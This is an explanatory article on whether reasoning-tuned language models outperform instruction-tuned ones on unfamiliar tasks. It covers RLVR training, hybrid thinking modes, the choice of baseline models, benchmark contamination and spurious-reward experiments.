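# Do reasoning-tuned language models outperform instruction-tuned ones on unfamiliar tasks, and how is the gap measured?

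## What is the difference between a reasoning-tuned and an instruction-tuned model?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train instruction-tuned models to follow requests and answer them directly, and reasoning-tuned models to write out their reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning-tuned models popular in late 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with a detailed account of its training.

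Reasoning-tuned models score much higher than instruction-tuned ones on competition mathematics and programming, which are also the subjects developers train them on most. Researchers disagree about how much of that advantage carries over to tasks unlike the training material.

In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs intermediate steps as it works through a question, and warns against assuming that such models reason as people do.

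### Pretraining and instruction tuning

Both kinds of model start as a base model, a network pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The base model for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as web pages and e-books with a substantial amount of mathematics and code. A base model can continue a text in many styles, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

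In instruction tuning, the developer first collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually comes next: people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. DeepSeek-V3 is an instruction-tuned model built on the same base as the reasoning-tuned DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues point out that responses written by people often omit the reflection and checking that went into them, so a model that imitates those responses gets little practice at either.

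An instruction-tuned model can still write out steps. In 2022, researchers found that adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to a question made models produce intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, and solve more problems. Reasoning-tuned models write a chain of thought without being asked, usually a much longer one, because their training rewarded it or gave them examples to copy.

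### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The main way to make a reasoning-tuned model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained directly from the base model, shows the method at its simplest. For each question, the model writes 16 responses, each with working and a final answer. A program compares mathematical answers with the known ones and runs code against a set of tests. Each response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model also earns a reward for putting its working between the required markers, but none for the quality of that working.

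The algorithm then compares each response with the rest of its group. If response $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, and it limits the size of each update.

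*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this scheme. First, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step. Second, when all 16 responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The method still worked well on mathematics. Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, although nobody had asked for this, and began to include checks and alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Guo and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which the model is solving $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree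 equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its working and followed instructions poorly. To address this in DeepSeek-R1, the company alternated RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on readable examples and ordinary writing tasks, then finished with a round of reinforcement learning that included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. A finished reasoning-tuned model has therefore usually had a good deal of instruction tuning too. Developers may also use some RLVR on models they sell as ordinary assistants.

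### Distillation

Distillation is the cheaper way to train a reasoning-tuned model. A strong reasoning-tuned model, the teacher, generates worked solutions to many problems. The developer typically discards those with wrong answers and trains a student model, often a much smaller one, to reproduce the rest by supervised fine-tuning, without any trial and error by the student. DeepSeek released several small models trained this way, and Guo and colleagues report that they outperformed the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

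A distilled model and an RLVR-trained model can produce similar-looking reasoning but may not perform equally well on unfamiliar tasks. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLVR generalised better than supervised fine-tuning alone. Experiments that group both kinds of model as "reasoning models" may hide a real difference by averaging their results.

### What the extra tokens contain

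A direct answer to $x^2 + 4x + 4 = 0$ needs two lines. Because 2 and 2 multiply to 4 and add up to 4, the equation can be written as $(x+2)^2 = 0$, so $x = -2$.

Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the Gemini models, includes a summary of the working that one of those models wrote before answering the same question. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The model reads off the coefficients and picks factoring, with the quadratic formula as a fallback.
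2. It tests 1 and 4, drops them because they add up to 5, then tests 2 and 2, which fit. This gives $x = -2$.
3. It solves the equation again with the quadratic formula and gets the same root.
4. It solves it a third time by completing the square.
5. It substitutes −2 into the original equation: 4 − 8 + 4 = 0.

The model had its answer by step 2 and used the remaining steps to check it. In another sample call on this equation, 886 of the 1,525 tokens were used for thinking. Most of that is unnecessary for a school quadratic, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 overthinks simple questions. On a problem where the first attempt is often wrong, checking gives the model a chance to find the error before it answers.

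### Hybrid models and effort settings

In early 2025, a user who wanted long reasoning chose a separate model, such as DeepSeek-R1 instead of DeepSeek-V3. Developers then began to build hybrid models, in which the same weights can run with thinking on or off. Raschka explains that after Qwen3's reasoning training, Alibaba fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples. Some contained full reasoning, and others contained an empty reasoning section followed by a short answer. To switch thinking off, the software around the model inserts the empty section, and the model continues with the answer.

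Effort settings replace the switch with a range of levels. During training, the developer includes an effort label in the prompt and penalizes length. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a per-token penalty that was larger at low effort than at high effort. Moonshot used a cruder rule for Kimi K3. On simple checkable tasks, a correct response scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response over its token budget scored −1. Moonshot trained nine specialist models this way, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and distilled them into one model.

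By late 2026 most leading models offered several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven values, from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. GPT-6.1 Terra accepts "none", according to OpenAI's model notes, while GPT-6.2 Astra rejects it. Anthropic has five levels, and its *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* states that users cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2. GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026) reported that Google replaced the Extended Thinking option in its Gemini app with Low, Medium and High in October 2026. Some of the strongest models therefore have no direct-answering version to compare against, only settings that reduce the reasoning.

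The settings also don't strictly control how much a model reasons. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance", and even the highest level does not guarantee that Claude will write out any reasoning on a given request. Conversely, Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may put reasoning-style text in its visible answer when its thinking budget is zero. A researcher comparing two settings therefore needs to count the tokens the model produces under each.

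### The training distribution

The training distribution is the range of problems that training draws on, together with how often each sort comes up. It appears explicitly in the goal of RLVR, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[R(o,y)]$$

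For each question $q$ drawn from the training distribution $D$, with known answer $y$, the model with weights $\theta$ writes a response $o$, which scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Training raises the average score over many such draws. The formula includes only questions from $D$, so any improvement on other questions is a by-product.

What goes into $D$ depends heavily on what a program can check cheaply. The reinforcement learning data for DeepSeek-R1 looked like this:

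| Kind of problem | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a known answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Running the code against tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic and puzzles | 15,000 | Automatic check of an option or number |
| General requests | 66,000 | Models trained to predict preferences or safety |

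DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct. It also did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, where evaluation takes a long time. Guo and colleagues say this is why DeepSeek-R1 was not hugely better than DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that gains follow the training data, because repairing a large codebase differs from a programming contest in other ways too.

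Developers have since widened the mix of training tasks. Kimi K3's training, for example, covered general tasks and work as an agent, and used learned reward models to score some of the work that a program cannot check. Which tasks are unfamiliar therefore depends on the model. Even logic puzzles were familiar to DeepSeek-R1, whose training set included Zebra puzzles (deductions from a list of clues) and ciphers.

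This makes a high mathematics score hard to interpret. A model that has become much better at the AIME may have learned to check its work, which would help with almost any task, or it may only have become better at contest mathematics.

### Two expectations

Some researchers expect the training to teach general habits such as checking, backtracking and planning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues for this from how language models work in *Why reasoning models will generalize*, published on Interconnects soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out. Writing out steps lets a model break a problem into small pieces, use more computation on the important tokens and keep intermediate results in view. Lambert describes the new training as teaching a model to allocate more computation to harder problems, a skill that isn't specific to mathematics. On this view, reasoning-tuned models should do better in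 many fields where no program can check the answer, though at a higher price.

The early evidence in the post was thin. It cited an OpenAI study in which safety training generalised to unfamiliar scenarios, but OpenAI had included safety policies in the reasoning training. It also cited DeepSeek-R1's high place on a creative writing leaderboard, but the model's training data included creative writing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a more technical argument, using theory and experiments, that RLVR can build new abilities. Models practise sub-tasks they can already solve, then chain them into solutions that the base model did not produce.

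Other researchers expect RLVR to improve models mainly on familiar kinds of problems. They argue that if training teaches nothing when every attempt fails, as with the group of 16 wrong responses, it can only reinforce what the model already gets right some of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* adds that rewards are especially scarce in domains or styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

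*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence for sharpening, a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. The study used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. RLVR often raised pass@k only when $k$ was small. When $k$ was large, the base model frequently did better than the trained one, as though training had made good solutions more likely without adding new ones.

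Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested a small model, OLMo-2-1B, at 13 checkpoints during RLVR on school-level word problems. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries was already 94.5% at the start and rose to 96.9%. They also planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, so the model's internal representation of a mistake had not become any clearer. This counts against the idea that RLVR teaches checking, but the model was very small and gained only about three points, so there was little improvement for better checking to explain. The 256-try figure also rose, whereas the study by Yue and colleagues would suggest a fall.

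Many people also doubted in 2025 that deep learning in general could handle tasks unlike its training data. *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known set of abstract puzzles, listed working "only in-distribution" among deep learning's drawbacks.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks. If it unlocks a readiness to check work and start again, the benefit could extend to unfamiliar tasks even though the model has learned nothing new. If it unlocks particular methods for contest problems, the benefit should be mostly limited to similar problems. Results on mathematics alone cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers can do so by measuring the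 gap between a reasoning-tuned model and a comparable instruction-tuned one on tasks increasingly unlike the training data. The gap should persist if the benefit comes from general habits and close if it comes from narrower methods.

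## Which two models should be compared?

Researchers measure the advantage of reasoning training by comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one that is otherwise as similar as possible. The reasoning gap is the first model's score minus the second's. No pair matches in every other respect, and choosing a different model for comparison can change the gap by tens of points.

### Four designs

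| Design | Example | Held fixed | Not held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate releases from one developer | GPT-4o and o1; DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Developer, sometimes the base model | Release date, training data, amount of training |
| Sibling models from one base | Qwen3-235B-A22B Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 | Pretraining, size | Everything after pretraining |
| One hybrid model, thinking on and off | Qwen3-8B | Weights | Answer length, quality of each mode's training |
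| Students trained on paired data | Two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base | Base model, problems, training method | Style, length and sometimes authorship of the answers they imitate |

The easiest pair to find is an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning-tuned model that the same developer has already released separately. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, but outsiders can't check whether GPT-4o and o1 do, because OpenAI has not released their base models. Developers also update their models at different times. Alibaba's Qwen team published 2025 AIME scores for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 (46.6%) and a May version of DeepSeek-R1 (87.5%). The 41-point gap includes the effect of anything else DeepSeek improved in those two months.

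Sibling models share a base, so differences in the base can't explain a gap between them. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared 15 small open models from seven families, pairing thinking and instruct versions where both existed. They had GPT-4o label the behaviour in 15,282 responses. The thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses and the others in 3–15%. Planning was about equally common in both groups on two of the text benchmarks. The instruct siblings were therefore doing some reasoning too, so the gap between siblings reflects a difference of degree, along with any other differences in post-training, which outsiders usually can't see in full.

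A hybrid model offers the easiest comparison, because the researcher only has to switch reasoning on or off. But the "off" setting can be a misleading baseline. The model may still reason, which shrinks the measured gap, or it may answer worse than a dedicated instruction-tuned model would, which inflates the gap.

Researchers can also build the pair themselves. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on matched data, one to imitate long reasoning and the other short, direct answers. On the 2024 AIME, the reasoning copy scored 22.0% and the direct copy 4.7%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, they scored 30.3% and 31.0%, although the reasoning copy wrote about 43 times as much. Boizard and colleagues (2025) used the same design in a controlled study of ordinary benchmarks.

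In this design, a student trained briefly on direct answers may be a poor stand-in for a commercial instruct model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the same group's Qwen3-4B student scored 46.2% when trained only on direct answers and 75.2% when trained only on reasoning. Alibaba's own hybrid Qwen3-4B scored 75.1% with thinking turned off, so much of the 29-point gap between the students probably arose because the direct-answer student was unusually weak. The students also learned by imitation, so their results may not apply to models trained by RLVR.

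### Reasoning with thinking switched off

Qwen3 switches thinking off by inserting an empty reasoning section, but the model can still reason in the answer that follows. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "leakage" and measures it in Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 63% with thinking on, at an average of 11,394 tokens per answer, and 24% with thinking off, at 4,062 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a plain instruction-tuned model of similar size, scored 7%, at 1,729 tokens.

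The researchers also counted reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". On the AIME, Qwen3-8B produced 12,184 of them with thinking on and 184 with thinking off, while the instruct model produced none. In one geometry problem, Qwen3-8B with thinking off worked through several steps in its visible answer, wrote "Wait — this is not correct" and ended on 51, whereas with thinking on it reached the right answer, 113.

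An answer can contain reasoning even if it has few reflective words. A second language model, used as a judge, detected reasoning in 92–100% of the answers from three Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, but in none of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

These results show that "off" is not a direct-answer mode, but they are weak evidence of how much the leakage raises its score. Qwen2.5 is an older generation of model, so its 7% also reflects weaker pretraining. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, is also uncertain, because the paper gives 59.9% in one comparison and 75.4% in another. The prompt in the geometry example included an instruction to reason step by step, which makes visible working more likely in any mode.

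A controlled experiment in the same paper gives a better estimate of the size of the effect. Wang and colleagues trained three student models from the same Qwen2.5-7B starting point, one on reasoning, one on direct answers, and one, the hybrid, on a mixture of both. On MATH500, the reasoning student scored 86.7% and the direct student 53.1%, a gap of 33.6 points. The hybrid scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, a gap of 8.7 points, so testing only the hybrid would have missed about three quarters of the gap between the other two students. With thinking off, the hybrid averaged 2,971 tokens, against 430 for the direct student, and its answers contained many reflective words.

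The leakage varied greatly between tests. On the much harder AIME, the same hybrid with thinking off averaged only 854 tokens, used one reflective word in the entire run and scored 5.0%, close to the direct student's 2.3%. The gap on AIME was 24.3 points between the hybrid's two modes and 31.0 points between the separate students.

The researchers reduced leakage by using more training data, raising the share of direct answers, and teaching reasoning first before mixing in direct answers. A two-phase recipe with 140,000 examples cut the length of MATH500 answers with thinking off from 1,085 tokens to 585 without lowering accuracy, so the reasoning it removed was apparently unnecessary. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the same recipe roughly halved the length of these answers but lowered their accuracy from 81.0% to 60.6%. Accuracy with thinking on stayed at about 85%, so the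 gap between the two modes grew from 4 points to 24.

### When the "off" mode is too weak

The order of training also gives a reason to suspect the opposite fault. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms that the non-thinking mode was added late in the training of the large Qwen3 models. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller ones, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, got both modes by distillation from the large models. A mode added late or copied from another model may be worse at answering directly than a model built only for that.

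Qwen soon separated the two. In July 2025 the team announced that it would stop using hybrid thinking and "train Instruct and Thinking models separately", in a statement quoted by VentureBeat (2025). It then released both as successors to the hybrid Qwen3-235B-A22B. The scores that Qwen published allow a comparison of the gap before and after the split:

| Test | Hybrid, off → on | Gap | Separate models, Instruct → Thinking | Gap |
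|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 AIME (mathematics) | 24.7 → 81.5 | +56.8 | 70.3 → 92.3 | +22.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 32.9 → 55.7 | +22.8 | 51.8 → 74.1 | +22.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 62.9 → 71.1 | +8.2 | 77.5 → 81.1 | +3.6 |
| TAU2-Retail (customer service with tools) | 64.9 → 40.4 | −24.5 | 74.6 → 71.9 | −2.7 |

The AIME gap fell by more than half, mainly because the instruct side gained 45.6 points. The programming gap barely changed. In customer service, the hybrid had done far worse with thinking on than off. This deficit almost disappeared after the split, so the hybrid's thinking mode had weaknesses of its own. But these changes can't be attributed to the split alone, because Qwen also gave both models further training, and the thinking model had less room to improve on the AIME.

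Results from a smaller model make it more plausible that the hybrid is undertrained with thinking off. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares versions of Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME. With thinking off, the hybrid scored 26.9% at about 7,200 tokens per answer. The later, dedicated Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 60.4% at about 7,900, so extra length can't explain much of the difference. A first round of additional training raised the hybrid's score with thinking off to 43.9% and cut those answers to about 3,700 tokens, while its score with thinking on rose by less than two points.

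*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) offers a weaker hint. It disabled a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Qwen3-8B and ran the model with thinking off. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30.0% to 36.6%, or two more problems out of 30, but its score on another mathematics contest fell.

The dedicated instruct model is also a flawed baseline. *Path-Lock Expert* reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 averaged 9,932 tokens per AIME answer, with about two reflective words in each, and concludes that the model's only mode is really a reasoning mode. If Qwen trained it on reasoning too, using it as the baseline understates what reasoning training contributes. Using the original hybrid's weak "off" mode instead probably overstates that contribution.

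In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin, a former leader of the Qwen team, writes that the data made it hard to merge instruct and thinking models. Customers want an instruct model to be brief, cheap and exact about formatting, whereas a thinking model is rewarded for exploring alternatives at length. Unless the data is carefully curated, Lin writes, the merged model is usually "mediocre in both directions".

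Other teams had trouble with cruder ways of merging the two kinds of model. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the weights of a reasoning model and an instruct model, which could produce a model that mixed up its modes and wrote malformed reasoning markers. The developers then fine-tuned the merged model on identical prompts with both long and short responses. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that a simple merge of the thinking and direct-answer versions of OLMo-3-7B collapsed into a single behaviour.

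Hybrids are still a viable design. Lin lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as models whose developers chose to combine the modes. SemiAnalysis notes that Qwen itself returned to a single model with Qwen3.5, which Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* (2026) dates to February 2026. The quality of the "off" mode varies by model, and a researcher can check it against a dedicated instruct model from the same family, if one exists.

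### Base, instruct or distilled baseline

Many studies have no instruction-tuned baseline. Some compare a reasoning model with its raw base model, as Bangera and Gupta did with OLMo-2-1B. Others start from a model that can already reason, thanks to distillation, and measure what further training adds.

The choice changes the question as well as the number. After three rounds of the additional training in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization*, Qwen3-4B scored 79.9% on the 2024 AIME with thinking on. Three baselines give three different gaps:

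- It gained 6.3 points over the distilled model from which training began, also with thinking on. This is the effect of the extra training.
- It led Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by 19.5 points, which is what a user would gain by choosing it over that instruct model.
- It led the original hybrid with thinking off by 53.0 points, a figure that combines the extra training with the effect of switching thinking on.

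A raw base model may also keep writing after it solves a problem, or put the answer where the grading program can't find it. Post-training of any kind tends to fix both, so a gain over the base model can reflect answers that are easier to grade as well as better reasoning.

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that an instruct model is often no stronger a baseline than its base version. They tested 16 models from five families and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% with no worked examples in the prompt, 32.7 percentage points more than the instruct version. With eight worked examples, the base model's lead shrank to about four points.

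The study also used MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations far from the usual mathematics benchmarks. The base version scored higher than the instruct version by 6.8 points for Llama3-70B and 6.1 for Kimi-K2. The instruct version scored higher by 4.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but both of these are hybrids rather than pure instruct models.

The test favoured the base models by forcing each of their attempts to begin with a different likely token, while the instruct models' 20 answers were sampled at random. Forced variety helps when only one attempt has to be correct. The gap also depended on the grading program. On MATH500, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another. The exact size of the instruct models' deficits is therefore unreliable, but the result still shows that an instruct model is not automatically harder to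 beat.

This complicates the reading of any reasoning gap. Write $S_R$, $S_I$ and $S_B$ for the scores of the reasoning, instruct and base models. Then

$$S_R - S_I = (S_R - S_B) + (S_B - S_I)$$

The first bracket is what the reasoning model gained over the base, and the second is what instruction tuning lost. In the Llama3-70B example the second bracket is 32.7 points, so a reasoning model that only matched the base would still score 32.7 points above the instruct model. The instruct model is still the right baseline for someone choosing between two finished models. To find out whether reasoning training added an ability or only avoided a loss, a researcher also needs the base model's score, obtained with the same prompts, sampling and grading.

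## How can one tell that a task lies outside the training distribution?

A task is out-of-distribution if it differs in some stated way from the tasks in a model's training data. Papers often call their test problems "new", "unseen" or "held-out" without stating the difference. The words cover at least five cases:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The item | A 2025 AIME question, for a model trained on earlier AIME questions |
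| The difficulty | A logic-grid puzzle with many clues, for a model trained on easy ones |
| The combination of skills | A problem from OMEGA, a generated mathematics benchmark, that needs two techniques the model has practised only separately |
| The subject | A question about contract law, for a model whose RLVR covered only mathematics |
| The format | A game whose rules the model must discover by acting, for a model trained on written questions |

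Splitting a benchmark at random into training and test halves shows only that the test items are new. A model can still do well on them by learning how that benchmark's questions work. At the other extreme, a game with hidden rules may be new in all five ways, so one can't tell from a low score which kind of novelty caused it.

### Ways to establish novelty

The most direct way to keep test tasks out of training data is to keep them secret. ARC-AGI-2, the second set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize, has 120 fully private tasks and 120 "semi-private" ones. Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that the semi-private tasks carry some risk of leaking. Even if the test tasks stay secret, developers can still train on public tasks of the same kind.

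Researchers can test a model on problems published after its training cutoff. The AIME, a US mathematics contest, is a convenient source, but its questions are no longer unseen once the next generation of models trains on them, and a new question may rely on an old idea. The 2025 AIME set also has only 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences in score mean little.

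A program can generate unlimited new problems. For *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built RandomCalculation, a set of calculations with up to 20 steps that use whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. A particular 10-step expression is very unlikely to have appeared online before. But arithmetic is familiar, so these problems are new examples of a familiar task, and the longer ones are also harder. A developer could also train a model on problems from a similar generator.

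Another approach is to choose models whose developers disclosed their post-training data. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) selected 18 models with known reinforcement learning data from an initial 466 on Hugging Face, then sorted subjects into seen and unseen for each model. But the disclosure covers only the last stage of training. Seven of the 18 started from models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One of these, DeepCoder, used only code in its reinforcement learning, so mathematics counts as unseen for it, even though its starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

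### Searching a whole training corpus

Outsiders can check all of a model's training data only if the developer publishes it, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. The model comes in a Think version and an Instruct version built on the same base, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the Instruct version had some too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Instruct model was trained from a checkpoint of the Think model that had already learned to imitate long reasoning. In a trial with the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from that checkpoint raised the average benchmark score from 44.5% to 47.8%.

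Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of test items. A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from a test item but so similar in substance that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The researchers used numerical representations of the texts to find the training examples most similar to each test item, then had a language model judge which pairs were duplicates.

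They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of their test problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and the corpus contained another function that does this. Developers' filters mainly match shared strings of text and miss most such pairs. The best filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. Some of this overlap is hardly a leak, since any large collection of code will include a function for flattening lists, but it does mean that the exercise is not new to the model.

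The same group then measured how duplicates affect scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark of long story problems such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on those puzzles and by just as much on the half it had not trained on. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, because the model improved on new items from the same benchmark but not on a related one. However, Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so the unchanged score is weak evidence that nothing transferred. Training on duplicates of MBPP coding exercises did transfer to HumanEval, a similar benchmark, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

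Three different models still gained 10 to 11 points on held-out MuSR puzzles when the training data contained a more realistic number of duplicates, four of each puzzle in 10,000 examples. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the earlier fine-tuning, and gains were larger when a better model wrote the answers, so the models fine-tuned on them were partly learning how a stronger model solves such puzzles.

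Even a search like this can't prove that a task is new. It left 99% of the pretraining data unexamined, and the language model that judged the pairs missed 30% of one type of Codeforces duplicate.

### Benchmark questions that Qwen models can recite

Most of the matched pairs in the previous section were Qwen models, often tested on MATH500 or the 2024 AIME. Wu and colleagues found strong signs that Qwen2.5 had seen both tests in pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word:

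| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (US school contest) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| 2024 AIME | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 2025 AIME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One prompt contained only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which was about whether $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then solved it correctly. Llama continued with a different question about divisors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions, and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%.

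Mathematical skill can't explain this, because even a good mathematician can't guess the rest of a question after seeing half of it. The test misses some contamination, since a model may have learned from a paraphrase without being able to recite the original. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3, so the AIME 2024 and MATH500 gaps in the previous section come from tests the models had probably seen.

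*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes another way to detect contamination, by removing the working and checking whether the model can still give the answer. Olmo 3's developers say they used the MATH training set, but Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered 22.1% of problems from that set correctly without working, only slightly above the reference score of 17.0%.

### Gains from random rewards

Wu and colleagues were following up a strange result from a month earlier. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the group-comparison algorithm that DeepSeek used, but with progressively worse rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised MATH500 accuracy by 29.1 points from a baseline of 49.4%. Rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding responses by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

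Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly didn't improve, or got worse, when trained with rewards that didn't use correct answers. The effect also depended on the age of the test. Random rewards added about 10 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the training cutoff of all the models, Shao and colleagues measured changes between −0.4 and +4.5 points for the rewards that didn't use correct answers.

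Random rewards can have an effect because the algorithm limits each update. Suppose a token's probability can change by at most 20% of its old value. A token with probability 0.5 can then move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the limit restricts only decreases for very likely tokens. On balance, those tokens therefore become even more likely, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

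Researchers disagree about what training with random rewards brought out in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of writing Python code in its working without running it. Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't, and training raised the share of responses containing code from 65% to over 90%. Wu and colleagues think the training brought out memorised answers. On RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems whose answers the model could not have memorised, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random ones did not. They conclude that this rules out mathematical ability as the explanation, but the evidence is weaker than that. Writing code may help much less with long decimal arithmetic than with contest problems, and they had to use a different, graded reward.

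Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores, and that much of the apparent improvement disappeared when they removed it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the related objection that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which need no training.

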